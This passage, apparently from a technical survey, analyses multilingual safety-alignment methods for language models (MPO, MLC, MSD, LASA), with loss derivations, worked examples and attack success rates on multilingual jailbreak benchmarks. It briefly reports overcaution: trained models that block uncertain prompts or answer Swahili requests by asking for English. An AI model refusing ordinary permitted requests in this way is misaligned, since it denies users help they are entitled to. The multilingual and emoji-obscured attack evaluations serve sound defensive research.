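The gradient of the first term for one item is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_1 = 2\beta\,\big(\beta\,\mathrm{RG}^t - \mathrm{RG}^d\big)\,\nabla_\theta \mathrm{RG}^t$$

Llama's average reward gap is 0.05 in Swahili and 1.58 in English, and $\beta$ is 1. The difference is −1.53, so the loss is 2.34 and the factor in front of $\nabla_\theta \mathrm{RG}^t$ is −3.06. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so this update widens the Swahili gap. It raises the average log-probability of the refusal's tokens and lowers that of the unsafe answer's tokens.

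How far the gap moves depends on the learning rate and on how sensitive the gap is to the parameters. If each update moved the gap by one-tenth of the push, an invented rate, and nothing else interfered, training would go as follows:

| Update | Swahili gap before | Push | Swahili gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.06 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 2.45 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.96 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 0.41 | 1.42 |

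The push weakens as the gap approaches 1.58. If the gap overshoots to 2.00, the factor becomes +0.84 and the next update narrows the gap. According to an appendix to the paper, the model would then keep or even enlarge its gap, but this contradicts the paper's gradient formula.

The training was short. For Llama, Zhao and colleagues made two passes through their 700 pairs in batches of eight, or fewer than 200 updates.

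### Where DPO and IPO stop

| Method | Preference it measures | Where the loss reaches its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Change since the start of training, summed over tokens | At no finite value |
| IPO | Change since the start of training, summed over tokens | At the same value for every pair |
| MPO | Current preference, averaged over tokens | At a value set by the English gap for that item |

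DPO's gradient on a correctly labelled pair never quite reaches zero. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove that minimizing the DPO loss can also leave even the preferred answers with almost no probability, because the loss depends only on how probable the two answers in a pair are relative to each other. Their proof covers a simplified case in which no answer appears in more than one pair and the model can set the probability of each answer separately.

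MPO's first term has a similar weakness. The model could reach a Swahili gap of 1.58 by making both answers less likely, as long as the unsafe one drops further. That probability would shift to other text, and the loss doesn't determine whether that text is safe.

IPO has a finite target, but it is the same for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this strengthens training on pairs where the true preference is weak and weakens it where the preference is strong. IPO also measures change from the starting model, so its optimum is the starting model's preference plus a constant, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows. If the model starts with a much stronger preference for refusing in English than in Swahili, IPO's optimum preserves that gap. MPO's target doesn't depend on the model's initial preference in Swahili, so reaching it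 would close the gap.

SimPO uses the same length-averaged measure as MPO. It subtracts a margin inside a logistic loss, so it still has no finite target. On MultiJail, SimPO lowered Llama's average ASR from 31.9% to 23.0%, while MPO lowered it to 6.0%.

### What swapped labels do to MPO

Zhao and colleagues neither state nor test the results in this subsection, which are deductions from their published loss.

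Suppose that an annotator marks the wrong answer as safe in an English pair, and a translator copies the pair into Swahili with the same mistake. Both reward gaps change sign, but the loss doesn't change:

$$\big(\beta\,(-\mathrm{RG}^t) - (-\mathrm{RG}^d)\big)^2 = \big(\beta\,\mathrm{RG}^t - \mathrm{RG}^d\big)^2$$

The second term uses only the English prompt, so it doesn't change either. With Llama's figures, the English gap becomes −1.58 and the Swahili gap −0.05. Training moves the Swahili gap towards −1.58. At that value the real refusal is ahead by 1.58, the same as with the correct label. DPO would instead make the unsafe answer more likely in both languages.

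MPO therefore doesn't need a label for the safe answer, only that the two answers are listed in the same order in both languages. The frozen model's preference in English determines which answer training favors in the other language. This protects against flipped English labels at any flip rate, including the copied errors that break rDPO's assumption of independent flips, and the developer doesn't have to estimate that rate.

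The closest published parallel to MPO is Fisch and colleagues' method, which trains a language model so that the differences between its implicit rewards match those of a separate reward model. Like MPO, it uses a squared-difference loss, and it works on unlabelled pairs of answers. With biased preference data, the method did significantly better than DPO and IPO. But the reward model first had to learn from labels, so label errors could still enter at that stage. In MPO, the equivalent risk lies in the model's earlier English safety training.

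MPO has no such protection when the order is wrong in only one language. Take a Swahili pair with its answers swapped and an English pair in the correct order. MPO now trains the model to prefer the unsafe Swahili answer by 1.58. If a share $\rho$ of otherwise similar Swahili pairs has this error, the average loss is

$$(1-\rho)\big(\beta\,\mathrm{RG}^t - \mathrm{RG}^d\big)^2 + \rho\,\big(\beta\,\mathrm{RG}^t + \mathrm{RG}^d\big)^2$$

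Its minimum is at $\beta\,\mathrm{RG}^t = (1-2\rho)\,\mathrm{RG}^d$. With 20% of the Swahili pairs swapped, the target falls from 1.58 to 0.95, the same proportional loss as for IPO. The gradient from a swapped pair also grows as the model moves further from that pair's wrong target. When the true gap reaches 1.58, correct pairs contribute no gradient, while a swapped pair contributes one of magnitude 6.32. DPO's gradient on a swapped pair can't grow in this way, because $\sigma(m)$ never exceeds 1.

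Translation software normally keeps the answers in order, so one-sided swaps should be rare in Zhao and colleagues' data. They would be more common if a developer collected answers separately in each language and used an unreliable judge to pick the safe one.

Mistranslation is the more likely problem. If a refusal loses its negation in translation, the English reward gap still favours it, so MPO trains the model to prefer the mistranslated response, as DPO would. MPO's finite target limits how far a single bad pair can move the model in the wrong direction.

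If the frozen model ranks answers wrongly in English, MPO does harm even when the preference data are perfect. Suppose the model's reward gap is −0.3 in English, slightly favoring the unsafe answer, but 0.4 in Swahili, favoring the safe one. MPO then trains the model to become less safe in Swahili regardless of the label, whereas DPO would follow the correct label. Such items could be common for the models from the first section that were least safe in English. Even when the model behaves as intended in English, MPO spreads English standards to other languages. Zhao and colleagues defend this by treating safety rules as universal.

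### How much the English gap contributes

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the target has to come from English. In one set of runs, they replaced the English gap with the same constant for every item. In another, they used the gap from Arabic, Bengali or Swahili. The table orders the Llama results by the size of the target. ASR is the average over six languages on MultiJail, in per cent. MT-Bench tests general instruction-following. GPT-4o scores the responses from 1 to 10, and the table gives the average over seven languages.

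| Target | Average size | ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 31.9 | 5.17 |
| Bengali gap | 0.04 | 58.2 | – |
| Swahili gap | 0.05 | 44.5 | – |
| Constant | 0.1 | 56.9 | 4.82 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 21.2 | 5.09 |
| Arabic gap | 0.60 | 17.0 | – |
| Constant | 1.0 | 7.2 | 4.99 |
| English gap (MPO) | 1.58 | 6.0 | 5.25 |
| Constant | 1.58 | 5.1 | 5.17 |
| Constant | 2.0 | 2.1 | 4.47 |
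| Constant | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.69 |
| Constant | 10.0 | 2.4 | 4.16 |
| Constant | 20.0 | 3.4 | 4.65 |

The paper's results differ too little and too inconsistently to support its conclusion that a separate target for each item, as in MPO, is better than a constant of 1.58. The paper says the constant brings only limited gains, but it gave a slightly lower ASR than MPO, 5.13% compared with 5.98%. (MPO's six printed language scores average 5.50%, which is still higher.) MPO did better on MT-Bench, but only by 0.08 points, and the constant left the score the same as before training. MPO had the lower ASR in English, Chinese, Korean and Swahili, while the constant did better in Arabic and Bengali.

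The size of the target matters much more. Very small targets made the model less safe than before training, probably because they narrowed reward gaps that were already wider than the target. Targets of 2 or more gave the lowest attack success rates but damaged general ability. With a constant target of 2.0, the Arabic MT-Bench score fell from 5.43 to 3.43. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to excessive parameter changes.

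The size of the gap also largely explains the results for the other reference languages. Arabic's average gap is 0.60, and with Arabic as the reference, ASR is 17.0%, which falls between the results for constants of 0.5 and 1.0. According to the paper, using Arabic brings no meaningful improvement, but the average ASR fell by almost half. ASR rose only in Swahili, from 37.8% to 46.4%. Using the Bengali or Swahili gap as the reference did about as badly as using a constant of 0.1.

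The constant version would also need less data, since it could train on Swahili pairs without parallel English ones. The second loss term would still need English prompts, but these could be unrelated to the Swahili ones. However, the constant version would lose the protection against swapped labels. A constant stays positive when the answers are swapped, so a mislabelled pair would train the model towards the unsafe answer in every language.

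Results on Qwen provide some evidence that the choice of reference language matters beyond the size of its reward gap. MPO lowered Qwen's average ASR from 37.6% to 30.3% with Chinese as the reference, but only to 35.6% with English. The two gaps are almost the same size, but Qwen was already slightly safer in Chinese. This is only one comparison on one model, and most of the difference comes from Bengali and Swahili. Even with Chinese as the reference, ASR in Swahili was still 92%, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to Qwen's weak grasp of the language.

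Freezing the reference mattered much more for Llama than for Gemma. When the model being trained also supplied the English gap, Llama's average ASR rose to about 65% and its English ASR rose from 15% to 57%, while Gemma's average rose only from 6.8% to 8.0%. In this setup, a model can lower the loss by narrowing the English gap, without improving Swahili. Zhao and colleagues note that both gaps could collapse to zero.

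### The second term and length averaging

Further runs removed or replaced other parts of MPO, again with Llama:

| Version | ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.91 | 5.17 |
| MPO | 5.98 | 5.25 |
| No term for English representations | 4.87 | 4.86 |
| KL penalty in place of that term | 42.06 | 5.32 |
| No length averaging | 45.13 | 5.41 |

Without the second term, the model became slightly safer but followed instructions less well. The decline was mostly outside English. The Japanese score fell from 5.26 to 4.41 and the Bengali score from 4.11 to 3.46, while the English score fell by only 0.06. Keeping the model's behavior on English prompts stable therefore seems to protect its general multilingual ability, a benefit that is not obvious from the formula.

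MPO aims to bring other languages up to the model's original English level, but it also lowered Llama's English attack success rate (ASR) on MultiJail from 14.6% to 2.2%. Training on refusals may have made the model more cautious overall. The general ability tests don't measure whether it also refuses more harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The result with a KL penalty is harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues argue that the penalty keeps the model too close to the reference model for the gaps to align. That could explain a small improvement or none, but not why the ASR was ten points higher than before training.

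Removing the length average was even worse, and the paper attributes this to bias from long unsafe answers. A worked example suggests how it could make a model less safe than it was at the start. The numbers are invented, except that the averaged gaps match Llama's:

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 20 tokens at −0.40 each | 40 tokens at −2.00 each |
| Unsafe answer | 60 tokens at −1.98 each | 120 tokens at −2.05 each |
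| Averaged gap | 1.58 | 0.05 |
| Summed gap | 111 | 166 |

Models often split Swahili words into more tokens than English ones, which makes the long unsafe answer even longer. The summed Swahili gap is then larger than the English gap. Matching the English gap would mean narrowing the Swahili gap from 166 to 111, which makes the unsafe answer more likely relative to the refusal. This may happen in practice, since Llama's figures under DPO's summed measure were higher in Bengali and Swahili than in English. The evidence is indirect because that measure also subtracts a reference model's log-probabilities.

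### Better and worse translations

Zhao and colleagues tested how translation noise affects MPO by translating the training pairs with the 600-million, 1.3-billion and 3.3-billion-parameter versions of Meta's translation model, NLLB (No Language Left Behind). The larger versions generally translate more accurately. MPO had the lowest ASR on MultiJail with all three, and its results changed little. The results of five other methods, including DPO and IPO, varied considerably more.

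This supports the claim that MPO tolerates imperfect translations, but not that it tolerates wrong labels. Every translated pair kept its original order, so the flip rate was the same in all three datasets. The test didn't include rDPO. Zhao and colleagues also didn't report how many translations were wrong in each dataset, so it is hard to say how much noise MPO can tolerate.

They also varied the amount of data from 100 to 400 pairs per language. MPO's results stayed stable, while the other methods sometimes got worse with more data. The paper presents this as evidence that the quality of the training signal matters more than the quantity of data. Another possible explanation is that MPO has a finite target. Once a model has matched the English gap, extra pairs with similar targets change it little, whereas DPO keeps widening the gap on every pair.

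Two other datasets came from methods that use language models to create preference pairs. MAPO samples several answers in the target language and uses a translation model to rank them by how well they match the answer in the dominant language. In LIDR, the model itself translates English preference data. Trained on MAPO's data, Llama had an average ASR of 4.7% with MPO and 16.4% with DPO. On LIDR's data, the figures were 5.6% with MPO and 34.5% with DPO plus a term that raises the probability of preferred answers.

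The MAPO experiment is the paper's closest test of wrong labels in the target language, since an automatic ranking is bound to put some answers in the wrong order. A direct test would swap the preferred and rejected answers in a known share of the Swahili pairs, first on their own and then together with their English counterparts. If the deduction from the loss is right, MPO's performance should drop in the first case and stay the same in the second.

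## Training on translated prompts without target-language answers

MPO works fairly well with imperfect translations, but it still needs a translated safe answer and a translated unsafe one for every prompt. Two other methods require translating only the prompts. Multi-lingual consistency (MLC) extends the safe behaviour learned from English preference training to a language such as Swahili by making the model process a Swahili prompt much as it processes the English one. Multilingual self-distillation (MSD) teaches the model safe behaviour in Swahili using the answers that the same model gives when its context also includes the English prompt.

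### A common direction for translations

Bu and colleagues presented MLC at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It adds one term to ordinary training in a single language:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ can be the DPO loss on English pairs or the loss of a similar method, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term.

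To compute $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$, the model reads one prompt in $m$ languages. For each language $\ell$, the method takes the model's internal vector $h^{(\ell)}$ at the last token of the prompt, by default from the final layer. A small linear layer, which trains along with the model, transforms this vector, and the method then scales the result to length 1:

$$z^{(\ell)} = \frac{W h^{(\ell)} + b}{\lVert W h^{(\ell)} + b\rVert}$$

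The $m$ vectors become the columns of a matrix $Z$. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_m$ (numbers here, not the logistic function) measure how strongly the columns extend along $m$ perpendicular directions. Their squares always add up to $m$. If all the columns lie on one line, $\sigma_1 = \sqrt{m}$ and the rest are zero. The loss rewards a large share for $\sigma_1$:

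$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(\sigma_1^{(n)}/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp\big(\sigma_j^{(n)}/\tau\big)}$$

$N$ is the number of prompts in the batch, and $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how quickly the loss decreases as the vectors align. Bu and colleagues found that $\tau = 0.2$ gave the best balance.

Take three invented vectors: (1, 0) for English, (0.8, 0.6) for Chinese and (0, 1) for Swahili. Real ones have far more dimensions. The singular values are 1.41, 1 and 0. Dividing by 0.2 gives 7.07, 5 and 0, the first of which has an 88.7% share after exponentiation, so the loss is $-\log 0.887$, or 0.12. The table compares this with other arrangements:

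| Arrangement | $\sigma_1$ | $\sigma_2$ | $\sigma_3$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at right angles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| The example | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Swahili moves to (0.6, 0.8) | 1.61 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.008 |
| All three identical | 1.73 | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 |

In the example, the direction for $\sigma_1$ is (0.8, 0.6), which happens to be the Chinese vector. Training therefore pulls English and Swahili towards Chinese. The consistency loss gives English no special role, unlike MPO, which compares every language with a frozen English reference. Only the DPO term preserves the English refusals.

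Under the formula, a Swahili vector pointing exactly the opposite way from the others would be perfectly aligned, because it lies on the same line. This doesn't seem to happen in practice, since Bu and colleagues measured high similarities between all ten languages after training. The loss also doesn't keep different prompts apart, so a model that gave every prompt the same vector, harmful or harmless, would minimise it. Only the DPO term is left to prevent that, and the team's DPO data contained only prompts with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe dispreferred one.

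### What MLC gains and costs

Bu and colleagues trained on 2,835 English pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o translated the prompts into nine other languages, and the team discarded failed or poor translations. The table shows the percentage of safe answers to 180 held-out prompts in some of the languages, with the average over all ten:

| Model | Training | English | Bengali | Swahili | Pashto | Kurdish | Average |
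|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 93.3 | 53.3 | 6.1 | 21.1 | 12.2 | 59.6 |
| | English DPO | 99.4 | 70.6 | 7.2 | 30.0 | 17.2 | 66.4 |
| | English DPO with MLC | 99.4 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 95.6 | 92.2 | 94.4 | 41.1 | 18.9 | 81.8 |
| | English DPO | 95.0 | 92.0 | 90.9 | 48.7 | 16.6 | 81.5 |
| | English DPO with MLC | 98.3 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 96.8 |

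These gains are large for a method that adds only prompts, and they extend to languages outside the training set. In five such languages on MultiJail, Qwen's average ASR was 8.1% before training, 3.6% after English DPO and 0.5% with MLC. Smaller Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters averaged 94% and 92% safe answers. The added term helped less with supervised fine-tuning, where the underlying English training was weaker.

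Safe replies aren't always useful, however. Bu and colleagues report that the trained model often replies in English to prompts in low-resource languages and tends to block prompts it is unsure about. In one example, a Swahili prompt asks which country "we" should bomb, and the model replies in English that the question seems to be in Swahili and asks the user to rephrase it in English or another language. That reply is harmless, but it doesn't show that the model recognised a dangerous request. Bu and colleagues don't report how many replies are of this kind, so it is unclear how much of Swahili's 92.8% they make up.

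Variations on the method show how safety trades off against general ability. MMMLU-lite consists of multiple-choice knowledge questions in 14 languages. All figures are percentages for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Version | Safe answers, average | MMMLU-lite |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.6 | 55.2 |
| English DPO | 66.4 | 54.6 |
| DPO with MLC | 95.9 | 52.7 |
| MLC without the linear layer | 98.1 | 47.4 |
| MLC with an autoencoder in place of the linear layer | 83.2 | 47.4 |
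| Cosine loss in place of the singular-value loss | 98.1 | 45.9 |

English scores on the same kind of test barely changed in any version. Scores in the other languages dropped, by an amount that depends on how strongly the loss pushes the languages' vectors together. The cosine loss averages $1-\cos$ over every pair of languages. When the Swahili vector moves in the three-vector example, the cosine loss drops from 0.53 to 0.21, while the MLC loss drops from 0.12 to 0.008, so MLC stops pushing much sooner. The linear layer probably weakens the constraint too, since training can satisfy part of the loss by adjusting $W$ and $b$ instead of the language model.

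A developer can reduce the drop in MMMLU-lite scores in other ways. Applying the loss at middle-to-late layers instead of the final layer gave better scores but less safety. Weights $\lambda$ of 0.2 to 0.4 raised the score above its level before training, while safety peaked around 0.8. The drop also doesn't occur in every model, as Gemma's score rose from 49.3% to 54.6% with the standard settings.

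### From translated answers to the model's own

MLC still requires good English answers because it can only transfer to other languages what the model learns from the English training. Distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model, can remove that requirement if the teacher is already safe.

SDRRL, a 2024 method for improving general multilingual ability, took a step in this direction by training on translations of the model's own English answers. As Bu and colleagues describe it, the developer mixes English and target-language versions of each prompt and answer, so a Swahili question can be paired with either a Swahili or an English answer. The developer also adds translation exercises and text that switches between languages, uses automatic filters to remove answers in the wrong language, and then trains the model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

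SDRRL's results vary widely. In Bu and colleagues' run, Gemma's English ASR on MultiJail rose from 1.3% to 33.7%. When Qin and colleagues applied SDRRL to Qwen3 8B, English ASR on the same benchmark fell from 13.7% to 3.8%. The teams used different models and prompts, and neither team explains the difference in results.

MSD replaces the translated answers with the model's own output in the target language. Qin and colleagues run one model in two roles, student and teacher. The student receives only the Swahili request for the neighbour's Wi-Fi. The teacher receives that request, its English version and an instruction $\mathcal{C}$ to reason in English and then answer in Swahili. Training updates only the student, and afterwards the model no longer needs the English version or the instruction.

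The extra information makes a large difference before any training takes place. These are average ASRs in per cent over the ten MultiJail languages:

| Model | Without extra information | As teacher | Student after on-policy MSD | Student after off-policy MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.7 | 5.7 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.0 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
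| Llama 3 8B | 21.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Both Llama 3 students ended up slightly safer than their teacher, so the teacher's attack success rate does not strictly limit how safe a student can become. The Qwen3 students remained much less safe than their teacher.

### The distillation loss

At each position $t$ in an answer $y$, the student and the teacher each assign a probability to every possible next token. Writing $x$ for the target-language prompt and $x^*$ for the English one, MSD without its token weights minimises

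$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim q}\left[\frac{1}{L_y}\sum_{t=1}^{L_y} \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_S(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\;\|\;p_T(\cdot\mid x, x^*, \mathcal{C}, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

$p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, $L_y$ is the length of the answer, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. For each position,

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S\,\|\,p_T) = \sum_{v} p_S(v)\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

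where $v$ runs over all tokens. This is the reverse KL divergence, because the average uses the student's probabilities. The forward version uses the teacher's.

Suppose the teacher would open its reply with "Siwezi" (I can't) or "Samahani" (sorry) with probability 0.49 each, and with "Anza" (start) with probability 0.02. Treating each word as one token, compare two students:

| | Siwezi | Samahani | Anza | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
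|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.58 |
| Student B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

Student A almost always refuses, but in only one of the teacher's two ways. Student B copies both refusals but starts to comply a third of the time. Reverse KL slightly favours A, which is clearly the safer student, while forward KL strongly favours B. In the experiments, reverse KL also led to lower attack success rates on the team's translated PKU-SafeRLHF prompts: 1.8% versus 3.8% with forward KL for Llama 3, and 7.6% versus 9.5% for Qwen3.

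The distribution $q$ determines which model writes the answer $y$. In on-policy MSD, the student writes it. If the student begins its Wi-Fi answer with "Anza", the teacher's probabilities show how to continue from that unsafe opening, for example by turning to a refusal. In off-policy MSD, the teacher writes the answer, so the student trains mostly on safe openings and gets less practice recovering from unsafe ones. This may explain why on-policy training did much better than off-policy training for Qwen2.5 and Llama 2. For the other two models, the results were close, and off-policy training did slightly better on PKU-SafeRLHF.

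### Weighting the tokens that matter

A refusal usually depends on a few words, while most of the other tokens in a reply are grammar, politeness or explanation. Qin and colleagues therefore multiply the divergence at each token position by a weight, which they call dual-perspective safety weighting (DPSW).

The first factor measures the teacher's confidence. From the teacher's $K$ most likely tokens, with probabilities rescaled to add up to 1 (written $\bar p_T$), it is

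$$w_t^T = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{v}\bar p_T(v)\log \bar p_T(v)}{\log K}$$

The numerator is the entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and $\log K$ when all $K$ are equally likely. The team chose $K=32$, so a weight of 0.9 could mean that the teacher gives 89% to one token and 11% to another.

The second factor measures the student's disagreement. If $y_t^*$ is the teacher's most likely token,

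$$w_t^S = 1 - p_S(y_t^*\mid x, y_{<t})$$

The raw weight $w_t$ is the product of the factors. For example, suppose the teacher's weight is 0.9 at two tokens. If the student gives the teacher's choice a probability of 0.10 at the first token, the raw weight is $0.9\times 0.90 = 0.81$. If the student gives it 0.95 at the second, the raw weight is $0.9\times 0.05 = 0.045$, so the first token counts 18 times as much. MSD then rescales the weights to average 1 over the answer. In an answer of just these two tokens, they would become 1.89 and 0.11.

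Neither factor measures danger directly, so a confident disagreement about punctuation would also receive a high weight. To test the weighting, Qin and colleagues used GPT-4o, without giving it the weights, to mark the parts of 1,000 answers per model that determined whether they were safe. Tokens in those parts had moderately higher raw weights, averaging 0.189 in Qwen3 and 0.182 in Llama 3, compared with 0.112 and 0.117 elsewhere.

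The weighting also has a moderate effect on safety, and most of the improvement comes from giving the teacher the right information. On MultiJail, on-policy training without the weights lowered Llama 3's attack success rate from 21.2% to 3.3%, and adding them lowered it to 2.0%. Qwen3's rate fell from 21.7% to 11.1% without the weights and to 10.0% with them.

### What the teacher needs to see

Qin and colleagues tested which parts of that information matter, using on-policy training. In one version the teacher saw a ready-made refusal, as in some earlier forms of self-distillation. MGSM is a test of school mathematics in 11 languages. The figures are percentages:

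| Teacher's extra information | Qwen3 ASR | Qwen3 MMMLU | Llama 3 ASR | Llama 3 MMMLU | Llama 3 MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.68 | 64.65 | 21.21 | 48.17 | 56.04 |
| Ready-made refusal | 11.71 | 66.74 | 11.55 | 18.58 | 30.65 |
| English prompt only | 15.59 | 66.18 | 6.98 | 30.31 | 16.00 |
| Instruction only | 11.59 | 67.19 | 8.00 | 34.56 | 38.62 |
| English prompt and instruction | 10.04 | 66.76 | 2.03 | 48.16 | 58.11 |

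The ready-made refusals cut Llama 3's MMMLU score from 48.17% to 18.58%. Random guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%, so the model probably often failed to produce a usable answer. Qin and colleagues suggest that the student picks up a shortcut from a teacher that already has the refusal, and learns to refuse without learning to recognise harm.

That can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3 also lost much of its general ability when the teacher saw only the English prompt and so had no refusal to copy, while Qwen3 lost none in any version. Llama 3 seems fragile under this kind of training, and it avoided the damage only when the teacher saw the full set of information.

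Qwen3's MGSM average rose from 64.9% to 74.0% under the full method, with the largest gain in English, where the model had scored only 51.6% before training. Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers raised the average almost as much, to 73.4%, so the gain probably has little to do with self-distillation.

The teacher also has to stay fixed. Some earlier work recommends updating it gradually, replacing a share $\alpha$ of its parameters with the student's at each step. With Qwen3, an $\alpha$ of 0.01 lowered ASR by about one point on PKU-SafeRLHF but raised it from 10.0% to 12.0% on MultiJail. An $\alpha$ of 0.05 raised ASR on MultiJail to 35.5%, far worse than before training. At that rate, the teacher's original parameters make up only about half of it after 14 updates, so the student soon imitates its own mistakes. MPO failed in a similar way on Llama when its English reference could change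 during training.

### A safe source language and a usable target language

Qin and colleagues warn that a teacher with weak safety training, or one that makes poor use of the extra information in its prompt, could pass its failures on to the student or even amplify them. English would be a doubtful source for models that are least safe in English, like those described in the first section.

The language with the lowest ASR was not the best source language for training. Before training, Qwen3 had an ASR of 6.4% in Chinese and 13.7% in English on MultiJail. But when Qin and colleagues gave the teacher a Chinese prompt and a Chinese instruction, the trained student's ASR averaged 11.8%, compared with 10.0% with English. English also did better in the off-policy version and on the PKU-SafeRLHF test. They present this as a sign that the source language is flexible, which is fair because both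 sources worked, but the experiment doesn't explain why the less safe source did slightly better. Since the teacher has to reason in the source language, its reasoning ability in that language may matter as much as its refusal rate.

The model's ability in the target language also limits the results. After off-policy MSD, Qwen3 still had an ASR of 63.8% in Swahili, but 57.1 points of this came from invalid answers and only 6.7 from unsafe ones. In one example from Qin and colleagues, the untrained model misread a Swahili question about selling sex as a question about a wedding, then produced a loop of repeated words. The trained model identified the request as harmful in its English reasoning, but its Swahili reply was still nonsense. Better Swahili text in pre-training would help here more than another safety method.

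Swahili wasn't in MSD's training data, so the transfer to Swahili had to happen through shared parameters. To gauge how far transfer went, Qin and colleagues measured the divergence between student and teacher before and after training. For Llama 3, it fell by 34% in the four training languages and 30% in the six others. For Qwen3, it fell by 39% and 33%. They rightly add that lower divergence alone doesn't prove that safety transferred, since a student could also move closer to its teacher in style.

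### Reading harm from a middle layer

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *LASA* that models often understand a Swahili request better than their refusals suggest. Their method, language-agnostic semantic alignment (LASA), searches for the layer where a prompt's internal vector depends more on its meaning than on its language, and checks that layer for signs of harm.

The search for this layer uses prompts translated into several languages. At each layer, it groups the vectors once by meaning and once by language, and scores both groupings with the Silhouette score. For one vector, that score is

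$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance to the other members of its own group and $b$ the average distance to the nearest other group. A Swahili prompt at distance 2 from its translations and 5 from the nearest other prompt scores 0.6 in the grouping by meaning. LASA picks the layer where the average score for meaning exceeds the score for language by the most. In the seven models that Yang and colleagues examined, it lay between 43% and 68% of the way through the network, for example at layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B.

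Next, the developer freezes the language model and trains a small classifier on the vectors from that layer to label prompts as benign or malicious. The classifier has less than 0.2% as many parameters as the language model. Finally, the developer trains the language model to use the classifier's score as an additional input when it answers, so the classifier stays in place when people use the model.

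LASA avoids target-language answers only in languages it doesn't train on. Its training data must include prompts with harm labels and answers marked desirable or undesirable. Yang and colleagues trained on English, Chinese and Korean data from PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback, a general dataset. They used no answers or safety labels in Swahili or Bengali, so the results in those languages show zero-shot transfer.

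Its main version uses a loss based on KTO, so the fairest comparison is with KTO on its own. The table shows ASR in per cent, averaged over MultiJail and a translated HarmBench:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, ten languages | Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | Qwen2.5 7B, ten languages | Qwen2.5 7B, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 52.0 | 18.8 | 71.0 |
| KTO | 4.4 | 22.0 | 10.7 | 65.0 |
| LASA with KTO | 2.8 | 12.0 | 4.1 | 19.0 |

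The classifier helps most for Qwen in Swahili, but it doesn't help in every case. Llama's ASR on HarmBench in Bengali was 17% with LASA and 15% with KTO alone. Replacing KTO with supervised fine-tuning or another preference loss changed the ten-language averages by little more than a point.

The choice of layer matters more. With the classifier on Llama's final layer, average ASR was 8.0%, worse than with KTO alone. MLC was safest when applied at the final layer, but it uses the layer differently. It changes the vectors to make them agree across languages, and a change close to the output affects the answer most directly. LASA reads the vectors as they are, so it needs a layer where the vectors already agree across languages.

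LASA also depends on how well the model understands the target language. Across Qwen2.5 models, the classifier's accuracy on Swahili prompts rose with the models' scores on Swahili knowledge questions and then levelled off. The fitted curve matches the data very closely ($R^2 = 0.988$), but it has three adjustable constants and covers only one model family. LASA mostly preserved general ability. Qwen's multilingual knowledge score rose from 48.8% to 58.3%, while its other two multilingual scores fell slightly.

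Hidden intent is harder to detect from a single reading of the prompt. Yang and colleagues tested requests written partly in emoji. LASA's ASR was 3% when the emoji were close in meaning to the words they replaced. When working out the meaning took several steps, LASA's ASR rose to 11%, compared with 4% for ORPO, an ordinary preference method.

### When a prompt is mistranslated

In the first section's Bengali example, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up. What a model learns from such an error differs slightly with each training method.

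SDRRL trains directly on the mismatch. The model refuses the English question about hot-wiring, and the training data pair a translation of that refusal with the harmless Bengali question. The translated refusal may also contain errors.

MLC doesn't train on Bengali answers, but a translation error can still make it pull the vector for warming up a car towards the vector for hot-wiring one. The strength of this pull depends on the other translations. If nine of ten vectors are identical and the tenth is at right angles to them, the singular values are 3 and 1 and the loss is only about 0.00005. An isolated error would therefore do little damage when the other languages already agree. Errors that recur across languages would be harder for the correct translations to outweigh.

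Bu and colleagues tested worse translations by switching from GPT-4o to NLLB, and by corrupting 30% of GPT-4o's sentences with cuts, stray characters and unrelated text:

| Prompts | Safe answers, average (%) | MMMLU-lite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.9 | 52.7 |
| NLLB | 96.8 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o, 30% corrupted | 96.6 | 45.8 |

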